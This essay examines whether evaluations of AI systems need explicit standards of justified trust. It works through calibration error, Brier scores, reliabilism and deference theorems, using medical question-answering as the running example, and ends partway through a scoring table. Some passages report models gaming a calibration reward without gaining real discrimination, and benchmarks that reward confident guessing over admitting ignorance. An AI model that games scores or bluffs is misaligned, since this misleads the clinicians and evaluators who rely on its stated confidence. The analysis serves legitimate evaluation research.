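# Whether evaluations of AI systems' beliefs and outputs need explicit standards of justified trust

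## What is being judged, and by what measures

Developers and outside testers mostly evaluate an AI system by asking it questions they already know the answers to. They count how many it gets right, and many also ask how confident it is and compare that confidence with its success rate. These are descriptive metrics, which measure what a system does but not whether that is good enough. A normative standard is a requirement that a system or its user ought to meet, such as how much evidence a person needs before acting on an answer. Whether AI evaluations need such standards is partly a technical question for statistics and machine learning, and also an old question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief.

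A dermatologist has examined a patient and settled on a diagnosis. She then describes the case to a medical question-answering system that is right 92% of the time, and it names a different disease. Should she change her mind?

The 92% is realistic. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which compared several models with physicians on 90 medical questions, the physicians scored 85.6% and the pooled models 94.4%, though with so few questions the gap could be due to chance. So the dermatologist may well be using a system that has a better record than she does. But it gets 80 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and she can't tell from its accuracy rate whether this answer is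 one of them.

### Three objects and two questions

An evaluator could be judging the output, a belief, or the system as a whole. The output is the text on the screen, which names either the right disease or the wrong one. Judging a belief makes sense only if the evaluator is willing to say that the system believes the patient has rosacea and does not merely produce the sentence. Nobody observes such a belief directly; people infer it from what the system says across many prompts, or from its internal activity. The 92% describes the system as a whole, since it measures a tendency across a set of questions.

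That tendency was measured in one model on one set of questions. GPT-5 scored 77.1% on open-ended questions that Chanda and colleagues drew from case reports published after its training ended. The format changed along with the cases, so the drop has more than one possible cause. The 46 physicians in the same study saw answers from a different model, Llama 4 Scout, so the 92.7% is not evidence of how good the advice they received was.

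An evaluator can ask how well any of these objects performs, or whether anyone is entitled to rely on it. Once someone has fixed the questions and the correct answers, performance can be measured by counting. Entitlement depends on the person, including what other evidence they have and what they stand to lose. A dermatologist with a biopsy result and a patient reading at home may get the same output from the same system, but they may well not be equally entitled to act on it.

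### Accuracy, calibration and scoring rules

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, which is 0.92 for the dermatologist's system. For probabilities, accuracy means how close they are to the truth under some scoring rule, as discussed below.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: for every confidence level p, the probability that an answer is correct, given that the system stated p, equals p. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of p, so evaluators sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and look at the gap within each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of those gaps:

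ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, accₖ is the share of those that are right, and confₖ is their average stated confidence.

Suppose the dermatologist's system gives 100 answers. It states 95% confidence on 80 of them and gets 79 right. It states 70% on the other 20 and gets 13 right, for a total of 92 correct answers. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.0375 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.0375 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04.

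A rival system that also gets 92 out of 100 right, but attaches 92% confidence to every answer, has an ECE of zero. Its confidence doesn't help the dermatologist, because her answer carries the same number as all the others. With the first system, she would know to double-check the 20 answers marked 70%, which contain seven of the eight errors. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system scores 0.87 and the rival scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

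A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall without its confidence getting better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, which AUROC measures. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model during training for calibration as well as correctness. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because the model had shifted among a few frequently used confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes a similar outcome for the language model Jais. Rescaling brought its confidence on almost every question close to its average success rate, which made ECE small, but AUROC stayed between 0.579 and 0.600.

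The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the first system, the 79 right answers at 95% contribute 0.0025 each and the one wrong answer contributes 0.9025. The 13 right answers at 70% contribute 0.09 each and the seven wrong ones 0.49 each. The total is 5.70, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.057. The rival scores 0.0736. The two systems are equally accurate, but the rival does better on ECE and the first system does better on the Brier score.

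The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster thinks an answer has probability q of being right and reports p, its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration. ECE has a different defect, which is that a system can improve its score by discarding information. The first system could cut its ECE from 0.04 to zero by reporting 92% for every answer.

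The Brier score penalises ignorance as well as poor calibration, though researchers sometimes treat it as a measure of calibration alone. On four-option questions, somebody who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test fifteen models on 200 such questions, and five did worse than that. The study's finding that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated rests on a thin margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate at 82.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6, reported as the best calibrated, both have a Brier score of 0.103.

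*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of accuracy and calibration ranking models differently. Six models each answered 2,000 medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration (ECE 0.094). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy (88.6%) and first in calibration (0.060), just ahead of GPT-5 (0.063), which was the most accurate at 91.1%. A hospital choosing between Gemini and Claude would therefore pick Gemini for accuracy and Claude for calibration. Calibration varied even more by specialty than by model. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 on skin questions to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, so a dermatologist has better reason than a colleague in public health to take a model's stated confidence at face value.

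### Justification, reliance and trust

A belief or claim is justified if it is well founded, whether or not it turns out to be true. A lucky guess is true but unjustified, and a careful diagnosis based on good tests can be justified even if it is false. In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1988) compares justification to permission in ethics, describing a justified belief as one that a person may reasonably hold, given the aims of inquiry.

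To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will perform, which a person can do while having doubts. Most philosophical accounts treat trust as reliance plus something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* illustrates the difference with an alarm clock. If the clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed, as she might if a friend had promised to wake her and didn't. Philosophers disagree about whether the extra ingredient is goodwill, self-interest, commitment or something else. A language model probably doesn't have any of these in the relevant sense, so some philosophers would speak only of relying on AI. This report still uses "trust" because the word is too well established in the field to avoid.

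Justified trust is trust held on good enough grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from well-grounded trust, which requires that the trusted party actually be trustworthy. If a patient carefully checks a surgeon's credentials but the surgeon turns out to be a fraud, her trust was justified but not well-grounded. Internalists hold that the reasons for trust must be available to the person who trusts, while externalists hold that it can be enough for a reliable process to have produced the trust, even if she could not describe that process.

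Studies of doctors do not always distinguish trust from justified trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank AI outputs by how far they would rely on them, then counted a top rank as "Trust" and anything lower as "Not-trust". This measures which output a physician would rely on most, not whether she had good grounds for relying on it. Physicians also preferred the model's reasoning in 265 cases but gave its final output the top rank in only 153 of them, so approving of the reasoning did not always mean being ready to rely on the output.

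The physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied are a harder case. Each answered a question alone, then saw the system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 23 decisions, the physician was right at first, the system was wrong, and a citation seemed to support the system. The physician abandoned the right answer in 15 of them. When no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases.

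Those 15 reversals do not by themselves show that the physicians lacked justification, because apparent support was good evidence that the system was right. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the rest. Among disagreements where exactly one side was right and the physician saw a supporting citation, the system was right 121 times out of 144. No physician could tell from their own perspective whether a case was among those 121 or the other 23, and deferring would have been a good policy overall. The physicians might still have lacked justification if being entitled to defer required reading the source closely enough to see that it did not support the answer.

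### Describing and justifying

W. V. Quine made the best-known proposal for doing without such norms in his 1969 essay "Epistemology Naturalized". Philosophers since Descartes had hoped to derive science from something certain, such as reports of sensory experience. Quine thought this was hopeless, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. He suggested instead studying how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to a picture of the world, and asked, "Why not settle for psychology?" Someone evaluating an AI this way would record only which case descriptions lead to which diagnoses and how often the diagnoses prove correct.

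Kim agreed that the quest for certainty had failed, but he argued that certainty was only one answer to the question of what justifies a belief, so its failure was no reason to drop the question. He also argued that Quine had replaced the question of how far evidence supports a belief with the psychological question of how sensory input causes it. The causes will differ from one species to the next, while the degree of support does not depend on how the believer is built. Kim concluded that for epistemology to give up justification "is for it to go out of business".

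Kim further argued that even a purely descriptive science of belief needs standards of rationality to identify what it is describing. He reasoned that to find out what someone believes, an interpreter has to assume that the person's beliefs mostly fit together, and has to keep weighing which belief would be reasonable given the others. Studying brain states would not avoid this, he argued, because the scientist must either pick out the relevant states by matching them to beliefs, which requires the same standards, or stop studying beliefs altogether. The argument bears on anyone who wants to judge what an AI system believes, but it has much less force against an evaluator who only marks outputs right or wrong.

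Quine later denied that he had meant to abandon norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Naturalism in Epistemology* quotes him calling normative epistemology "a branch of engineering", a technology for reaching truth or successful prediction. Once the goal is fixed, what one ought to do becomes a factual question about what works. If a hospital wants the fewest missed melanomas per thousand patients, it can find out which system to buy by measuring how many each one misses. The entry objects that something has to fix the goal, and it is unclear that science can. Someone at the hospital also has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each melanoma caught.

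The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kim himself insisted that criteria of justification use only descriptive terms, because a rule that asks for "adequate evidence" has no content until someone specifies what counts as adequate. The standard "A doctor may act on an answer if the system got 95% right on cases like this one" is normative, but its condition is a measurement. They still disagree about which facts should be grounds for such permission, and whether an evaluation has to state the permission explicitly.

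There are four competing positions. The first is that an evaluation needs only to measure accuracy and calibration across a wide enough range of cases. Reliabilism, which ties justification to the reliability of the process behind a belief, supports this view. The second is that every score already contains a norm, because somebody chose what counts as an error, how heavily to penalize it, and how confident a system should be before it answers. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold a third position, that an answer must rest on good grounds as well as be correct. Others focus on the user, and say that a dermatologist, for example, is justified in trusting a system only as far as she can check what she is relying on.

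## The case that accuracy and calibration are enough

The first and simplest of these positions is that the dermatologist needs to know how often the system is right on cases like hers and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. On this view, once she knows both, a separate standard for when its answers are "justified" would add nothing. People who hold this view can keep the idea of justification, which Quine seemed to give up, by arguing that justification, trust and deference all depend only on how reliably a person or system gets things right, which an evaluator can measure.

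### Reliabilism and the espresso problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman did most to develop reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, summarize his theory as the view that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. Their example is Peter, who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he has counted. Counting small numbers usually gives the right result, so Peter's belief is justified even if he can't explain why counting works. A reliable process may occasionally fail, and one success doesn't make a process reliable.

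Under Goldman's 1976 definition, which Dorsch and Deroy (2024) adapt in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, a process is reliable only if it gives true beliefs in actual situations and would also give them in relevant situations that didn't arise. A thermometer stuck at 37°C gives the correct reading for every healthy patient, but it is unreliable even on a day when nobody has a fever, because it would have been wrong if somebody had.

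*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that if someone believes whatever an algorithm outputs, her probability of ending up with a true belief is the algorithm's accuracy over the relevant situations. This appeals to people who evaluate AI because measuring accuracy then also measures reliability, which reliabilists take to be what justifies a belief. The result depends heavily on which situations count as relevant, since one answer belongs to many sets of cases with different success rates (philosophers call this the generality problem).

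Reliabilism is an externalist theory, so a believer needs no access to the facts that justify her belief. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the internalist alternative, partly by arguing that reflective knowledge, unlike mere reliability, explains how human knowledge accumulates. That may be true of a research community, whose members build on each other's reasons, but it is less clear that a patient must understand her thermometer to be justified in believing she has a fever.

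Another objection is that a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable process. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compared true beliefs to cups of espresso, since a good cup tastes no better for having come from a good machine. Philosophers call this the value problem, or the swamping problem, because the value of the truth seems to swamp any value the process might have had. For example, if a 92%-accurate system and a coin toss both correctly pick rosacea as a patient's diagnosis, the treatment will work equally well either way.

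Goldman's reply, which Durán and Formanek quote, is that if a reliable machine made today's good espresso and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's espresso is more likely to be good than if today's was a fluke. Similarly, a doctor who got the right diagnosis from the 92%-accurate system has a 92% chance of getting the next one right, compared with at best an even chance for a doctor who tossed a coin between two diseases. The reply assumes that the machine stays the same, which is a safer assumption for coffee machines than for AI models, which developers often update or withdraw.

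Goldman replies that reliability is valuable for answers that nobody has confirmed yet. That is a real concession for a reliabilist who hoped to show that a justified true belief is better in itself than a lucky one, but it does little to weaken the case for accuracy and calibration. People test a system to decide what to do with answers they can't yet check, and for that they want to know how likely the answers are to be right. If anything, the espresso argument supports that case, since it suggests that a good process matters only as a way of getting correct answers.

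### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even if she can't follow the computation. Large simulations run through more steps than anyone could check, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. If justification required checking those steps, nobody would be justified in believing the results.

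A researcher still needs some way to tell which simulations are reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four. The first combines verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, with validation, which compares its results with real-world data. The second, robustness analysis, checks whether differently built models agree. For example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other modelled movement between populations. The third is the history of similar methods, and the fourth is the judgment of experts. Durán and Formanek give more weight to verification and validation than to expert judgment, which can be idiosyncratic.

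*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán argues that users need "reliability indicators", rather than a view inside the algorithm, to be justified in believing its outputs. He sorts these indicators into three types: technical performance, such as accuracy and low error rates; the scientific knowledge that experts have built into the algorithm; and scrutiny by the wider community. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its search method had worked well elsewhere, and its developers had built in established knowledge about diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the researchers who had proposed it largely accepted the point.

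Durán treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs, "not merely a matter of track record". He follows the philosopher William Alston, who held that a reliable instrument is one that would usually give good results if used across an appropriate range of cases. Durán doesn't defend this preference at length and thinks little in his chapter depends on it. A good reason for it is that a track record covers only past cases, and the user's case is new. A model that has memorised the test questions may have a perfect record without tending to get new questions right, and a well-made microscope is reliable before anyone has used it. A test score is therefore evidence of reliability rather than reliability itself, and the other indicators are further evidence.

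Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply this to people who work with AI. A person and a system achieve "complementarity" on a set of cases if together they make less error than either makes alone:

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Here L is the measured error, which nobody can calculate without the correct answers. A doctor who already had the correct answer wouldn't need the system, so she can't infer directly from past complementarity whether to rely on it now. Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as one indicator that the partnership is reliable. They also warn that it is only a relative measure. A doctor who is right half the time and a system that is right 52% of the time achieve complementarity if they reach 54% together, which is still not good enough for patients.

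Durán calls technical performance necessary but not sufficient, so his argument does not straightforwardly support the view that scores are enough. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 ID photos. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks one group above the other, was 0.954. Durán mistakenly describes this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, however accurate the network was. Criminality is a social and legal category, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

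An advocate of accuracy can reply that the network probably fails on accuracy too. Its score came from one collection of photos, and Durán himself doubts that it would hold up on a larger and more varied one. The advocate can reply similarly to his other examples. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Its prediction was statistically accurate, but doctors wrongly assumed that it compared patients who received the same care, so it was an accurate answer to a different question from theirs. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, agreed with local doctors in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. If the local doctors were right, testing in those countries was enough to expose the problem.

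A face classifier that stayed accurate on every population anyone tried would be the hard case. Durán would still say that its users lacked justification. A thoroughgoing reliabilist would have to say that they had it, though she could add that punishing anyone on that evidence would be unjust. Durán's position is awkward here because he defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If his indicators are evidence of that tendency, enough accuracy across enough cases would make them unnecessary. If they are separate requirements, justification takes more than reliability, and he is closer to those who think an answer must also rest on good grounds.

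### Doing without moral trust

Dorsch and Deroy argue that reliability can also serve the purposes people expect trust to serve. They are responding to calls for "trustworthy AI", such as the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. They think trust differs from mere reliance in being moral, since to trust someone is to expect her to do the right thing for the right reasons. They argue that current AI systems can't act for moral reasons, because that would require either emotions that respond to norms or an ability to understand a norm as a norm. In their view, calling such a system trustworthy encourages people to treat it as if it could act for moral reasons.

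They also argue that a morally trustworthy machine wouldn't help, even if someone could build one. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which American child-welfare staff use when someone calls to report suspected mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a risk score. The agency must investigate if the score is above a certain level, and a human screener decides if it is below. If a morally perfect person replaced the tool, the screener would still have to work out whether that person's score for a family was accurate, because being good doesn't make anyone better at estimating risk. An amoral agent who knew which factors predict neglect would be more useful.

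They think moral trust is useful when there is no track record. If your partner has never cut hair, you can't call them reliable at it, but you may let them cut yours because you know they care about you and will be careful. A developer who trains a system on cases with known answers doesn't need moral trust for this purpose, because she can find out how often the system succeeds.

Dorsch and Deroy therefore propose that the tool report what they call a reliability score alongside its risk score. A screener could then treat a risk score of 18 out of 20 differently when the tool is 80% confident in it than when the tool is 20% confident. They cite experiments in which such reliability scores helped people judge when to rely on a system.

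The proposal runs into trouble when they say which number to report. They suggest the F1-score and equate it with the model's confidence. The F1-score combines precision P (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) with recall R (the share of positive cases that the system flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a tool flags 80 of 100 children who are at risk, and wrongly flags 80 others, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.8 and its F1-score is 0.62. The F1-score describes the tool's performance on the whole test set, so it is the same for every child. It is no more useful to a screener reading one family's file than a constant 92% confidence is to the dermatologist. The screener needs a calibrated probability for each case. Dorsch and Deroy mention that some models, including the type this tool uses, do produce probabilities, so the mistake can be fixed.

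They limit their argument to systems trained on data with a ground truth, meaning correct answers that the outputs can be checked against. The argument therefore applies better to a skin-lesion classifier, whose answers a biopsy can confirm, than to a chatbot asked for life advice. Even their main example only partly meets the condition. The tool predicts whether child-welfare services will become involved with a family in the long run, which records can confirm, but the screener wants to know whether a child is in danger. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, which tends to raise the tool's score.

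Dorsch and Deroy don't think reliability is free of norms either. Calling a system reliable is a claim that can be correct or incorrect, and it is justified only if the system is consistently competent, including in relevant situations that haven't come up. Somebody has to decide what counts as competence and which situations are relevant. Dorsch and Deroy also want systems to explain their scores, for example by reporting that confidence would have fallen from 90% to 20% without a parent's recent drug charges. Such explanations go beyond accuracy and calibration, so their case is strongest as an argument against requiring *moral* trust and weaker as an argument that accuracy and calibration are enough.

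### Deferring to a better forecaster

The most precise argument for this position comes from the theory of deference, which concerns when to adopt someone else's opinions. The traditional answer is a principle called Reflection, which says that if you learn an expert gives rain a probability of 70%, you should too. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that this principle fails if the expert may be unsure that she is the expert. Suppose she is 70% confident that her opinions are the ones to follow. If you assume that her opinions are the ones to follow, you must be certain of it, but Reflection tells you to be only 70% confident.

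They replace Reflection with a weaker principle, Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, such as next week's rainfall, and let t be any number. You totally trust an expert about X if

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

and the same holds with "at most" and ≤ in place of "at least" and ≥. E stands for your own expectation. In words, if you learned only that her estimate was at least 10 millimetres, your own estimate would be at least 10 millimetres as well. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so the estimates are just probabilities.

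Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which reporting anything but your real estimate worsens your expected score. They also prove that you totally trust her about everything exactly when, for any decision, you prefer to use her probabilities instead of yours while keeping your own values. If the theorem is a good account of deference, deferring to an AI system requires only that you expect it to be accurate, not that it has goodwill or that you understand its reasoning.

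But the word "every" matters a great deal. Suppose you think rain is 50% likely tomorrow. A forecaster will announce either 99% or 1%, you think each is equally likely, and you expect her to be on the right side 80% of the time. Her expected Brier score is

0.8 × (0.01)² + 0.2 × (0.99)² = 0.196

Yours is 0.25, so by this measure you expect her to be more accurate. Another proper scoring rule, log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Her expected log loss is

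−0.8 × ln(0.99) − 0.2 × ln(0.01) = 0.93

and yours is 0.69, so by this measure you expect to be more accurate than she is. A third forecaster, who is right just as often but announces 80% or 20%, beats you on both.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| You: always 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 99% or 1%, right 80% of the time | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 80% or 20%, right 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.50 |

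You don't totally trust the forecaster who announces 99% or 1%, because if you learned that she had said 99%, you would put the chance of rain at only 80%. Relying on her forecasts can therefore lead to bad decisions. Suppose a roofer shares your opinions. She earns $100 if she works on a dry day and loses $900 if it rains, so she should work only when rain is less than 10% likely. If she uses her own estimate of 50%, she stays home and loses nothing. If she follows the forecaster, she works whenever the forecast is 1%. It rains on a fifth of those days, so she loses an average of $100 each time she works. If rain cost her only $150, following the forecaster would earn her an average of $50 each time.

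More generally, suppose you would act only if the chance of rain were above some threshold c. Let c be the loss from acting when it stays dry, and 1 − c the loss from failing to act when it rains. Following the forecaster gives an average loss of 0.1 for any c between 1% and 99%, while relying on your own 50% gives half of c or half of 1 − c, whichever is smaller. You should therefore follow the forecaster when your threshold is between 20% and 80%, and rely on your own estimate when it is more extreme. A proper scoring rule in effect averages over decisions like these. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives much more weight to the extremes, which is why they rank this forecaster differently. Many medical decisions have extreme thresholds. A dermatologist who would order a biopsy for a 5% chance of melanoma shouldn't decide against it because of a lower estimate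 from a system with the same pattern of errors, even if the system's Brier score is better than hers.

Dorst and colleagues note that expecting someone to have a better Brier score doesn't by itself commit you to any interesting principle of deference. Even a complete set of scores on yes-or-no questions can be too little to justify deferring to someone's decisions. In one of their examples, you give three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and you would follow an expert's probabilities on every yes-or-no question about them, including conditional ones. A bet pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert will want to accept it whatever her opinions turn out to be, but you expect it to lose 0.26. So an evaluation that marks each answer as right or wrong may miss errors that matter when a decision has several possible outcomes.

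Total Trust is less strict about calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on a quarter of days, 0% on another quarter, and 60% on the rest. It always rains when she says 100%, never when she says 0%, and half the time when she says 60%. She is overconfident at 60%, and her expected calibration error is 0.05. If you always say 50%, your calibration error is zero, but you should still let her decide for you. It rains on two-thirds of the days when she says at least 60%, so she passes the test for Total Trust, and her expected Brier score is 0.13 against your 0.25. *Local trust* makes the same point with a forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%. You would still rather delegate to her, provided you must choose before hearing her forecast.

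Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a shorter proof for the case of trusting an expert about everything. It measures inaccuracy by the bets a person would wrongly accept or refuse, which makes the link between accuracy and good decisions easier to see. The note's definition of strict propriety contains a misprint. The printed formula compares one forecaster's expectation of her own inaccuracy with a second forecaster's expectation of his own. Even the Brier score would fail that test, since someone who says 50% expects a penalty of 0.25 and someone who says 90% expects only 0.09. The correct definition, which Dorst and colleagues use, takes both expectations from the same person's point of view.

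### Whether the expectation of accuracy needs grounds

The theorem ties deference to what you *expect* about accuracy, and people can expect anything. A patient might expect her astrologer to be more accurate than she is about her health under every proper scoring rule. She would then totally trust the astrologer, and nothing in the theorem implies that she shouldn't. Dorst and colleagues set conditions that an expert's opinions must meet to be worthy of deference, but these concern how the opinions fit together and how they relate to yours, not whether they fit the facts. A critic can therefore object that the theorem leaves out the real question, which is what entitles someone to expect accuracy.

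A reliabilist can answer by applying her theory again. The patient's expectation is unjustified because an unreliable process produced it, whereas a doctor who formed hers by reading well-run trials is justified, even if she has forgotten the details. The doctor doesn't also have to prove that reading trials is reliable, so there is no infinite regress. This answer is consistent, but it gives little guidance to a hospital trying to find out whether its way of choosing systems is reliable.

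Durán and Formanek are dissatisfied with the answer for a similar reason. They think it leaves no room for scientific practices such as checking methods and arguing about whether the checks are any good. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may depend on a random-number generator, and nobody should trust the results if its numbers aren't really random. Their own view, the best-known form of reliabilism about computers, lets a researcher believe a reliable simulation without surveying its steps. But because the checks themselves can be disputed, it requires anyone who calls a verification method reliable to give reasons. They admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

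Waiting to see whether its expectations come true would be a sensible way for the hospital to improve them, but it wouldn't settle whether they were well founded at the time. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were.

A better reply is that the grounds are more measurements. If someone asks why the hospital expects the system to be accurate, it can point to test results, and if they ask why those results should carry over, it can point to tests on its own patients. People come to rely on thermometers this way, and nobody thinks thermometers need a special theory of trust. But measurements determine what to expect only when combined with a prior view of how much weight to give them. Suppose two doctors are each right 86% of the time on their own,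 and both learn that a system got 92 of 100 cases right. One had almost no opinion about the system beforehand, equivalent to having seen it get one case right out of two. She now expects it to be right about 91% of the time, so she defers to it. The other had a firm opinion, equivalent to having seen it get 70 right out of 100. She now expects it to be right 81% of the time, so she keeps her own diagnosis.

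Both doctors reasoned correctly from their earlier opinions, and both decisions are consistent with the theorem. To show that one of them is wrong, we would have to decide how much her earlier opinion should have counted, which is a question about evidence rather than the system's accuracy. Ordinary statistical rules may be enough to answer it, in which case evaluations of AI need no special concept of justification. They would still need a stated rule for how much evidence is enough, because a score of 92 out of 100 doesn't provide one.

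## The case that every score already contains a norm

People who think accuracy and calibration are enough can accept that a hospital needs a rule for how much evidence to demand, but they think the hospital adds that rule after the measuring is done. Their critics reply that the score already contains part of the rule. Whoever designed the test had to decide how a wrong answer compares with no answer, and that decision affects which system ranks higher. On this view, evaluators always apply a norm and can only choose whether to state it.

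### Marking that rewards guessing

The most common way to mark a test is to give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best policy under this scheme. Suppose a model doesn't know somebody's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In general, the marker will accept at least one answer other than "I don't know", so the model's probabilities that each possible answer will be accepted add up to at least one. If there are finitely many possible answers, at least one has a probability above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

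The proof concerns what earns the most points, which isn't necessarily what models do. To connect the two, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on prominent tests. They trace hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but that would lower its scores on most leaderboards.

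OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The evidence that evaluations help hallucinations persist is the incentive that scoring creates and a survey of tests. The research didn't test whether changing the scoring changes models' behavior.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten tests from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a confident mistake may score higher than an admission of ignorance. Ten is a small sample, and other tests do reward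 abstention. One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But developers use the surveyed tests to advertise their models.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it attached 0% confidence to every answer.

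### Confidence targets

Their remedy is to tell the model what an error costs. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The number t is the confidence target. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

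p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, 0.75 means three points and 0.9 means nine. (The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as two, but that is a slip, since two points corresponds to a target of two-thirds.) At a target of zero there is no penalty at all. Right-or-wrong marking is therefore a confidence target too, and it tells the model to answer however unsure it is.

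The two systems that the dermatologist compared earlier show the difference this makes. Both get 92 of 100 answers right, but the first states 95% confidence on 80 answers and 70% on the 20 that contain seven of its eight errors, while its rival states 92% on everything. If each answers only when its stated confidence is above the target, they score as follows:

| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Varied confidence | Always 92% |
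|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 76 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | 20 |

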